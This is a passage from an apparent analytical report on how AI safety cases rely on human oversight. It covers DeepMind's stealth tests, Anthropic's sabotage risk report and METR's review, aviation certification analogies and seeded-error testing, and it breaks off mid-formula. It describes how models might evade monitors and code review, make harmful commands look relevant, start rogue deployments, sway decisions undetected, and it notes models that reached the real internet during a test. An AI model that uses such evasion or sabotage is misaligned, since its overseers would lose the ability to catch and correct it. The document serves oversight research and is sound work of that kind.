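2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on test tasks.

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test the model had to hide evidence of its actions, and in another it had to get prohibited content past an automatic classifier.

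Neither step mentions an overseer, but DeepMind relies on human oversight to explain why the model's stealth would have to match that of the best humans. Its premise is that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". It argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need comparable skill.

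If that premise is false, an employee with no special talent for secrecy could do severe harm, and perhaps a model with modest stealth could too. Evidence that Gemini falls short of the best humans would then do little to show that it is safe, and the whole case would depend on the model's lack of situational awareness, which is weak support on its own. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven tests were variations on one problem, in which the model must realise it has to change a configuration file to finish its task. They also point out that a prompt or a stored memory could give a model the information it lacks.

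DeepMind presents the case as an inability argument, meaning that the model cannot do the harm. The reviewers noted that the case's reliance on oversight makes it look more like a control argument, in which safeguards stop a model that might otherwise do harm. Someone searching for oversight credit could easily overlook an inability argument, because it seems to be about the model alone.

### What the reviewers found behind the premise

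The review team's six members each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

DeepMind's diagram of the argument lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for the premise about human oversight. The reviewers found neither in the paper. The closest thing was the short passage on employees, which they judged to be an intuitive analogy. The analogy works only if ordinary oversight has really prevented severe harm by insiders, companies watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees, and AI agents resemble employees in the ways that matter for oversight, none of which DeepMind had established.

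The reviewers also looked for cases where severe harm had occurred under ordinary oversight, and give two main examples:

- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone.
- On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

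Nobody at either company needed exceptional stealth. A harmful change reached a powerful system, and the ordinary controls did not stop it.

Both examples are limited as evidence. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which for economic damage was $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of that. Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's passage on employees is about sabotage, and oversight that misses an honest mistake might still deter or expose a saboteur. But the premise as DeepMind worded it covers anything humans do, and a reviewer who approves a faulty update because it looks normal could approve a malicious one for the same reason. CrowdStrike therefore shows that the premise needs evidence, though it does not show how often oversight would fail against sabotage.

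The reviewers then wrote a counter-case, a structured argument that DeepMind had not justified its reliance on human oversight. They first object that nobody outside the company can tell what "default oversight" is. DeepMind does not say who reviews the model's work, who can approve or block an action, how quickly those people can intervene or how they would shut the model down. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

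The counter-case also lists reasons overseeing AI agents may be harder than overseeing staff. Agents can act faster and produce more work than people can realistically read. Many copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time. Companies have a commercial reason to relax permission checks, and people check less as their trust grows. Even attentive overseers are subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure. If the model also helps write the monitoring software, a fault in its work could weaken the oversight meant to catch such faults.

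Most of this is reasoning about what could go wrong, without measurements from Google. However, in one of DeepMind's own tests, a task called decision sabotage, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time. The reviewers consider this poor evidence about stealth, because persuasive skill, weak oversight or hurried users could produce the same result. The cause matters less when the question is whether people catch errors, since a person misled because they were in a hurry has still failed to catch the model. But the test differs greatly from Google's daily work, so the percentages cannot be used as failure rates for its real overseers.

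### DeepMind's side

DeepMind had raised several of these objections itself. It noted that AI agents might act faster than overseers, have more opportunities to cause harm than employees, or code in ways that reviewers cannot follow. It also acknowledged that oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of people, especially when reviewers face large volumes of AI-written code. Economic incentives, it added, might keep a developer from making the two equally strong. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, and limited it to the model's immediate successors within four months.

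Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither estimated these remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also call the evaluations thoughtful, commend DeepMind for releasing them openly, and say its paper is more explicit about its argument and possible weaknesses than most public justifications for deploying an advanced model. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. They could review the company's reasoning only because it had been published, and a developer that publishes nothing avoids this kind of criticism.

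How much the gaps matter depends on what DeepMind used the safety case for, which the reviewers could not find out. The model card, a public summary of the model and its testing, cites the case, but the company's safety framework, published later, describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard they thought right for a deployment decision. If the case was a research exercise, that standard is too strict, and an analogy with employees is a reasonable starting point. If DeepMind relied on the case to deploy the model, it gave oversight credit to people whose task it had not described.

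### Human review in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a series of reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 covers Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that this risk is "very low but not negligible".

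The argument relies mainly on evidence that the model has no dangerous hidden goals and could not pursue complicated plans without making visible mistakes. Monitoring provides additional support. Anthropic examines eight routes to catastrophe and rates monitoring and related safeguards as moderate protection for five and weak protection for three. The ratings cover software and people together, so a reader cannot tell how much credit the people receive. Anthropic does say that its safeguards matter for most of the routes and that a major change to them could raise the risk substantially.

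Inside the company, people contribute in four main ways:

- **Reporting:** Employees report strange behaviour through feedback buttons and chat channels. Anthropic says it put only modest effort into evaluating how reliable these reports are.
- **Approving commands:** Claude Code, the company's coding agent, usually asks the user before it runs a command that is not on the user's approved list. Anthropic says this check appears weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Almost every command is harmless, so users stop being careful, and most of them approve code changes and simple commands automatically.
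- **Reviewing code:** A person must review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases. This covers most of the important code for model development and infrastructure, but only some research code.
- **Reading transcripts:** An AI supervisor checks at least a tenth of the code edits and commands for more than 90 per cent of employees. It flags about 10,000 cases a week. Other software filters and summarises them, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

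Anthropic tested the AI supervisor separately from the people who must act on its output. In the largest test, the supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial attacks. The company did not test the whole process from flag to human decision, or evaluate how well staff investigate suspicious behaviour once they have found it. It also gives no catch rate for the code reviewers.

Anthropic argues that for some routes, catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the others. This is plausible when there are many attempts. If staff have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, independently of the others, they have a 92 per cent chance of noticing at least one of 50, but only a 14 per cent chance of noticing at least one of three. Yet Anthropic applies this argument to targeted sabotage of safety research and hidden backdoors in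 code, both of which it classes as needing few harmful actions. It responds that a model like Claude Opus 4.6 would struggle to be subtle, so the chance of noticing each attempt would be higher than 5 per cent. That may be right, but it is another claim about what reviewers would notice. It is also doubtful that the chances are independent, since a trick that fools one reviewer may fool the next.

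### What METR made of the evidence

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an unredacted version of the report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk is very low but finds several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

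Anthropic had argued that if misaligned instructions spread to hundreds of copies of the model, a human operator would probably come across them. METR accepted this for use inside the company but not for use by outside customers, whom Anthropic monitors much less. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic revised the report. METR also disputed the idea that people can monitor a channel just because it carries plain text, since a harmless-looking string might still trigger misbehaviour in another copy of the model.

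METR's most practical recommendation is to red-team the review processes, including code review, by deliberately attacking them to see what gets through. METR also suggests raising the coverage of Claude Code monitoring from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

The review also shows that a safety case can count on people who have no oversight role. Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. METR points out that five of them first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR does not think such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring depends on the model's abilities being limited, so an error by these 16 people would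 also weaken the argument about overseers.

METR discloses that Anthropic could veto publication of the review, although this led only to a rewording of one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is broader and covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity. A developer that assumes its staff would know about such a group therefore needs to justify that assumption.

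By August 2026 Anthropic had published a new report that raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production codebases. If the number of reviewers has not grown to match, each has more code to read or reads it less closely.

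The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the new argument claim by claim. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the others fail if it is false. Anthropic argues that its models have little stealth and that modest oversight is therefore enough, whereas DeepMind assumed competent overseers and concluded that a dangerous model would need great stealth. Both arguments depend on how much stealth it takes to get past the actual overseers, which neither company has measured. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's staff would notice misbehaviour, because they learned only from a later review that models in a security test had reached the real internet.

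Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company has since extended its monitoring to most other kinds of internal agent use, and that some high-risk training environments will stay paused until someone has reviewed them manually. Wider coverage gives staff more chances to see a problem, but probably also more flagged cases to read.

### Comparison with the MCAS assumptions

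Boeing's assumptions about MCAS were wrong, but the company had written them down in specific terms. The AI developers' assumptions are harder to pin down:

| | Boeing: MCAS malfunction | DeepMind: default oversight | Anthropic: review of shared code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | A trained flight crew | Not defined | A human code reviewer |
| Cue | Aircraft movement the pilots did not command, heavier controls | Not stated | The proposed change to the code |
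| Expected action | Counter the movement, then follow the memorised procedure | Not stated | Refuse a harmful change |
| Time allowed | Immediate reaction, with four seconds in FAA guidance for a runaway stabiliser | Not stated | Before the code enters the codebase, with no set reviewing time |

Boeing's assumptions were explicit, so the NTSB could check them against the three flights. An investigator could not check DeepMind's premise this way. If an agent at Google caused serious damage, nobody outside the company could tell whether default oversight had failed or the agent had never been under it.

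Anthropic's code review is easier to examine because a known person looks at a known piece of code. The company also lists circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is that it deploys a new model where one of the eight routes clearly applies but fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of the model's behaviour. An auditor could check the number of staff, but that number doesn't measure how many errors they would catch.

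## Stating the oversight claim so that it can be tested

Boeing's assumptions about MCAS specified an overseer, a cue, an action and a time. A claim about AI oversight needs to specify these too, along with the failure condition and the share of failures that the organisation can tolerate overseers missing. The failure condition is needed because people who are good at spotting one kind of error can be poor at spotting another. The tolerable miss rate is needed because no group of overseers catches everything, so testers need a limit to judge whether a result is good enough.

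The six parts fit into a short template:

> When a given **failure condition** occurs, a given **overseer** will notice it from a given **cue** and take a given **action** within a given **time**, and will miss no more than a given **share** of cases.

A miss is any error that does harm because nobody noticed it, or because somebody noticed it but did not stop it in time. If the organisation can tolerate misses in 5 per cent of cases, it needs a catch rate of at least 95 per cent.

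### Rewriting a vague claim

"A human reviews all high-risk actions" could appear in a safety case for almost any AI system. The sentence leaves open who decides which actions are high-risk. It would also be true if an employee opened every request and approved it without reading it.

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. The agent asks the developer to approve each command before it runs. For this invented case, the company could replace the vague sentence with the following claim:

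| Part | Question to answer | Answer for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | What goes wrong, and what harm follows? | The agent proposes a command that would delete or overwrite data outside its own project |
| Overseer | Who checks, and with what knowledge? | The developer who assigned the task, knows the project and has practised on examples of harmful commands |
| Cue | What reveals the error? | The text of the command, including the location of the files it would change, with no alarm |
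| Time | How long does the overseer have, and how long does a proper check take? | The agent waits for an answer, and reading one command properly takes 40 seconds |
| Action | What must the overseer do? | Reject the command and pause the agent |
| Tolerable misses | How many errors may get through? | No more than 5 in 100 such commands |

The company needs a separate claim for each failure condition. If the agent proposed sending a password to an outside server, for example, the cue would be the destination address, which a developer watching for deletions might overlook. Nobody can write a claim for every possible error, so it makes sense to start with the most severe failures that the safety case expects a person to stop.

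The last row depends on how much harm the company can accept. Suppose its agents propose a command of this kind 40 times a year, and the company can tolerate two data losses a year. It can then accept misses in 5 per cent of cases. If it does not know how often its agents propose such commands, it has to measure that first or assume a cautiously high number. It should also set the acceptable share of misses before the test, because otherwise it can declare whatever its developers achieved acceptable.

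*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a much longer template. Users describe the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation, and then how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The six-part claim could miss that risk, so an organisation with several overseers may want to use both. The longer template has a place for measurable results, such as reduced error rates, but none for how many errors may get through.

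### Checking the time budget

The first check of the claim needs only arithmetic. Suppose the agent asks the developer to approve 300 commands a day, and reading each one properly takes 40 seconds. Reading them all would take 200 minutes. If the developer can spare only 60 minutes from other work, that leaves 12 seconds per command, which is too little to read them properly, so the claim fails.

The same calculation works for any system that produces outputs for review. If *N* outputs arrive in a day, each takes time *t* to review properly, and the overseers have total time *T*, then the largest share they can review properly is *T* / (*N* × *t*). Here that is 60 / 200, or 30 per cent. If the developer reads 90 commands properly and approves the other 210 unread, and harmful commands are spread evenly among the 300, about 70 per cent of the harmful ones will get through, compared with the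 5 per cent that the claim allows.

In practice the developer would probably skim all 300 commands and might spot an obvious deletion in 12 seconds. But that is a different claim, and the company would have to test it with developers who have only 12 seconds per command.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that put psychologists and computer scientists under similar pressure. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, just under 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. Some also liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though the errors are unlikely to be there. The researchers wanted to learn what overseers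 need from an interface, so the workshops show how people cope with too little time but do not provide a catch rate for the template.

The company could fix its time budget by giving four developers an hour each, or by displaying commands so clearly that 12 seconds is enough to review one. It could also use software to approve routine commands automatically and show the developer only 90 a day. That would probably cost least, but the claim would then have to cover the software as well as the developer. If the software approves 10 per cent of the harmful commands, even a perfect developer cannot keep misses to 5 per cent. If it approves 2 per cent, the developer can miss only about 3 per cent of the harmful commands that remain.

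Meeting the budget does not prove the claim. The agent may issue 50 commands in ten minutes and then none for an hour, so the company should repeat the calculation for the busiest period. Reading harmless commands for long stretches is also tiring, so even a developer with 200 minutes to spare might read the last command less carefully than the first. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to prolonged passive monitoring.

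### Adapting the three certification checks

Aircraft manufacturers must check that the crew receives an indication, will recognise it and can be expected to act successfully in time. These checks also make sense for AI, but each is harder to pass.

A failing aircraft system can often trigger a warning because engineers know which measurement to watch, but an AI system can produce a wrong answer while its software runs normally. A language model may present an invented court case in the same format and tone as a real one, so the overseer can find the error only by comparing the output with something else. Gaube and colleagues suggest possible cues, including a breach of a professional rule, a mismatch with a reliable outside benchmark and a valid estimate of the system's confidence. They warn that monitoring gets worse when this information is hidden, arrives late or is scattered across systems.

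An organisation can test for a usable cue by asking an expert to separate correct outputs from faulty ones, with unlimited time but only the information the overseer will have. If the expert can't do it, better training or more time will not help the overseer, and the organisation has to supply more information, such as the source documents behind a summary.

In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, recognition requires the overseer to notice a cue and then interpret it correctly. AI systems can complicate interpretation by generating arguments for their own output. For example, a coding agent might propose a harmful deletion and describe the files as temporary copies. The claim should therefore specify whether overseers see the system's explanation, and any test should show them the same kind of explanation they will see at work.

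Even a bare output can influence the person checking it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant. The judge becomes more likely to consider the defendant dangerous and pays more attention to information that fits the score. Overseers might reduce this influence by forming their own judgement before they see the output. That suits a medical scan or a loan application, which the overseer can study first, but not the coding agent, because there is nothing to judge until the agent proposes a command.

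For the third check, the meaning of "in time" depends on whether the system waits for approval before it acts. If every command waits, the developer has no fixed deadline, but unread commands pile up and the developer faces growing pressure to approve them. If the agent acts first and the developer only watches, the deadline is the moment of harm, which may come before anyone can read the command. Gaube and colleagues say that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of many interacting agents, and that such systems may also need limits built in before deployment. For example, the coding agent's company could block access to files outside the project, which would protect the data even if the developer approved every command.

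Copies of a model can also make the same error at once. MCAS ran on every 737 MAX, but a faulty sensor triggered it only on the aircraft carrying that sensor. A software update could lead a coding agent to propose the same harmful command to 20 developers in one morning. If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of approving it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. But all 20 see the same text and justification, so if the justification is convincing, most of them may approve the command.

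This also has an advantage, because the first developer to notice the error can warn the others. The company benefits only if it has a quick way to report the problem and someone with the authority to stop every copy. The claim must also specify whether the tolerable share applies to each command or to the whole event. A 5 per cent miss rate per command may be acceptable for scattered errors but far too high if one approval can destroy a shared database.

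### What is easier to test with AI

AI oversight is in some ways easier to test than a pilot's response. Many AI systems can wait for a decision, whereas a pilot can't pause an aircraft in flight to study a failure. An approval screen can also record every command, the developer's answer and the time between them. The company could use a month of these records to calculate its time budget and count how many commands developers approved within two seconds. It couldn't tell from the records whether a developer who took 40 seconds to answer was reading the command.

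Oversight tests are also cheap to repeat. An aviation test may need a simulator and qualified crews, whereas the coding agent's company can put seeded errors in the screen its developers already use and make sure that the commands cannot run. It can repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. The developers' time still costs money, but when a test is this easy to repeat, the company has less excuse for relying on expert judgement alone.

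### What the overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight through the person who carries it out. They take risk reduction as its main purpose and argue that an overseer is effective if, and only if, four conditions hold:

- **Power to intervene:** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Access to relevant knowledge:** The overseer knows enough about the risk, the system and the available actions to decide what to do.
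- **Self-control:** The overseer can choose an action and carry it through, which requires enough attention and a clear state of mind.
- **Fitting intentions:** The overseer wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the interests of the people affected.

The first condition rules out what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. A "reject" button would also be a pseudo-option if the agent could get the same result with a slightly different command that needed no approval. An unattractive option still counts as real. For example, a factory worker who can halt a production line has the power to intervene, even if doing so is expensive.

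The developer with 12 seconds per command lacks the second condition. Self-control can fail even with plenty of time. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job watching self-driving vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Intentions can also be a poor fit without malice. The developer also wants to finish the software, and every rejected command delays it. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict for a manager who must both hire the best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness.

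Overseers may pay more attention if they expect to explain their decisions. But if they must write a report whenever they overrule the system, they may accept outputs they know they should question. Gaube and colleagues see a similar danger in productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. A company that tests its developers without their usual deadlines and paperwork may therefore measure a higher catch rate than it will get in daily work.

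The certification checks mostly concern the first two conditions. Regulators can assume more about a pilot's competence because pilots must be qualified for the aircraft and operations they fly. AI overseers rarely need a licence or train in a simulator, so the claim has to state what training and experience they must have. The test should include the least experienced people who meet that description. Sterz and colleagues report that practice with known system errors can help people recognise such errors later.

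Overseers can also lose skill. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) warns that pilots who routinely use automation may get too little practice to do the task without it. Gaube and colleagues raise the same concern about people who rely on AI. A developer who has not written a command unaided for a year may be worse at judging one. This is a reason to date the description of the overseer and recheck it later.

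The four conditions help explain why oversight fails, but they can't replace a test. An overseer needs "sufficient" knowledge and power, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is sufficient in a particular setting. The tolerable share of misses supplies a standard. If the claim allows developers to miss 5 per cent of harmful commands and they miss 20 per cent, their knowledge, power, attention or motivation was not sufficient for that claim, even if it had seemed adequate beforehand.

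Sterz and colleagues also connect effectiveness with blame, arguing that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. A developer who misses a deletion because they had only 12 seconds to read it would therefore not be morally responsible. The researchers caution that legal responsibility may follow different rules, so the developer could still be liable.

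### How aviation regulators classify supervision

The FAA published its framework in September 2025 as a first step towards common terms for automation. It classifies individual tasks, because one aircraft may automate some tasks fully and others only in part:

| Category | Role of the automation | Role of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Helps with the task | Performs the task |
| Supervised | Performs the task under the pilot's supervision | Monitors, corrects unwanted behaviour or takes over |
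| Alternative | Performs the task unsupervised, though perhaps not in all conditions | Performs the task when conditions rule out the automation |
| Autonomous | Performs the task unsupervised in all conditions | Has no means of performing the task |

The category helps determine how reliable the automation must be and what qualifications the pilot needs. Supervised automation relies on the pilot to recognise and correct errors while the system is working.

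If the developer has time to read only 90 of the coding agent's 300 commands, the other 210 run without effective supervision, even though the company would presumably describe the agent as supervised. For those 210, the agent is closer to alternative automation, which has to work safely with nobody watching. The company would need evidence that the agent seldom proposes harmful commands, or that technical limits keep such commands from doing harm, because evidence that developers are careful would not be enough for commands they don't read.

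The FAA calls criteria for judging whether pilots can monitor and intervene "critical", but its framework does not yet include them. The agency acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing system failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour and performance. It also makes the designer responsible for defining the pilot's role and ensuring that a qualified pilot can perform it. Under the same principle, an AI developer could not assign the remaining risk to an overseer without checking whether anyone could do the job.

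### EASA's proposals for AI in aircraft

In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classified AI into three main levels by how much authority it has. At Level 1, the system helps a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, it can choose and perform actions automatically, but the user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, either with a person monitoring it remotely (3A) or with no user involved (3B).

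EASA's Level 2 is the closest to the FAA's supervised category. EASA calls it "human-AI teaming", but the FAA advises against the word "teaming" because treating automation as a person can give people a false idea of its capabilities. The FAA's caution seems sensible for an oversight claim. A developer who thinks of the agent as a colleague may expect it to say when it is unsure, and so take the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well.

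A right to override the system at any time covers only part of the template, because the user also needs a cue and enough time to respond. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) likewise stated that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. If the FAA had pressed Boeing on that question, it might have learned that the simulator test left out the alerts a faulty sensor would cause.

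The same paper contains an example of credit for checking. Under EASA's approach, AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organisation uses unverified outputs in safety-related work, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A person who checks only a third of the outputs would not meet the verification condition, and a person who mainly reads the tool's own explanation arguably would not either. But EASA does not give a catch rate for the verification, so an organisation could check every output and still miss many errors.

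Under its 2024 concept paper, EASA would not initially accept AI trained on labelled examples in aircraft components at the two highest assurance levels, which require the most rigorous development. This could make pilot response credit more valuable to a manufacturer. If an expected crew response lowers the severity of a failure, it may also lower the component's assurance level enough for EASA to accept AI in it.

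EASA published its first proposed rules on November 10, 2025, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover AI that assists people or cooperates with them. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers would instead update them through a controlled process. This would make oversight easier to test, because the system in service would stay the same as the tested one until the next update.

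The rules are not final. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3. An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two forms of oversight in the draft. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system sends an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate automated system monitors the first. If that description is right, remote oversight depends heavily on the alert, because the person would have no cue to step in if the system failed to detect an error. Delegated oversight would need evidence about the monitoring software, since there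 is no human overseer to credit.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, with full oversight and ultimate responsibility. This position would rule out the arrangements in which nobody can intervene. But the crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had the authority to override MCAS, and a pilot with full authority still needs a recognisable cue and time to respond.

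## Measuring whether overseers notice errors

An oversight claim limits how many errors may get through, so someone has to count the errors that overseers miss. Ordinary work records can't provide that count, because an error nobody noticed looks the same in them as a correct output. Testers can instead mix known errors, called seeded errors, in with normal cases. Because they know where each one is, they can count both catches and misses. An organisation can also seed errors in live work, but it needs an initial figure for missed errors before it starts to rely on its overseers.

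### Running a seeded-error test

Take the company with the coding agent, whose developers may miss no more than 5 in 100 commands that would damage data outside the project. It could test that claim as follows:

1. The testers collect commands that fit the failure condition, from real incidents if possible, and include subtle ones as well as blatant ones.
2. An expert checks that each harmful command is recognisable from what the developer will see.
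3. The testers mix the commands into ordinary work on the normal approval screen, after making sure that none of them can run.
4. The system records every answer, including the answers to harmless commands.
5. Afterwards the testers ask the developers whether they noticed anything unusual, first as an open question and then directly.

If the expert can't recognise a command as harmful, the testers should count it as a miss or narrow the claim to exclude errors of that kind. They shouldn't drop the command as unfair, because the agent could still propose such a command in service, where no developer would catch it.

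The recorded answers also don't always show whether a developer noticed the error. A developer may reject a dangerous command for an unrelated reason, such as wanting the work done in another order, so it helps to ask for a brief reason with each rejection. Another may detect the error but fail to act on it, approving the command on the assumption that the agent knows best.

A wrong answer doesn't prove automation bias either. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors read breast images in a simulation where some of the AI interpretations were deliberately wrong. The researchers counted a response as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This rule is sensible, but a trainee might have made the same mistake without the AI. A comparison group that judges the same cases without AI would show how often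 that happens.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each answer in a detection test falls into one of four classes:

| | Overseer objects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty output | Hit | Miss |
| Good output | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate, which is the share of faulty outputs that an overseer reports, can mislead on its own because an overseer who objects to everything scores 100 per cent. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates two factors that affect the rate: sensitivity, or how well a person can tell faulty outputs from good ones, and response bias, or the person's tendency to report an error given a certain amount of evidence.

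Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of good outputs to which the overseer objects:

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Criterion, a measure of response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the person can't tell the two kinds of output apart. A positive *c* means the person is reluctant to object, and a negative *c* means they object readily.

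Suppose two developers each judge 50 harmful commands and 950 harmless ones:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands rejected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Harmless commands rejected | 95 of 950 (10%) | 380 of 950 (40%) |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Criterion *c* | 0.2 | −0.5 |

Developer B has the higher detection rate but is worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. B also stops the agent needlessly 380 times, which no project would tolerate for long. If B's manager insists on A's false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and B's ability to tell the commands apart stays the same, B's detection rate will fall to about 60 per cent. The company should therefore report false alarms next to every detection rate, and check that its overseers could keep objecting that often in daily work.

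These formulas can fail when a test contains few errors. A developer who catches all five planted errors has a hit rate of 100 per cent, for which *z* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes a common correction that adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors. The developer's hit rate then becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92 per cent.

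Measuring overall accuracy can also miss a change in response bias. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said the theme was present. People who explored the evidence with the system's help, but without a recommendation, needed about as much evidence as people who had no AI. They also took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

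A hit in that experiment meant finding a theme, so the experiment does not measure how often people catch AI errors. It does show why the type of mistake matters, because if investigators used such a system to identify suspects, the same accuracy could come with more false accusations. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but no different threshold, so Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift. However, they tested members of the public, and professionals might behave differently.

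### Why people miss rare errors

Most laboratory tests contain far more errors than real work does, which makes people seem better at finding errors than they are. Psychologists discovered this with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an image of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first experiment on this effect, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

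Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar difference among experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. This raised the share of screening cases with cancer from about 0.3 to only about 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

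All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. The false-alarm rate was 20 per cent in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Together with the miss rates, these give a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, while *c* falls from 0.2 to −0.3. The radiologists seem to have been more willing to report cancer when it was common, and perhaps also better at recognising it. But the settings differed in other ways too, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them.

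*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. This shift in threshold was not reliably smaller for professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than for novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be an overestimate. All the studies used images, and people reading code or loan files might respond differently.

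Some reluctance is reasonable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, which in terms of oversight is:

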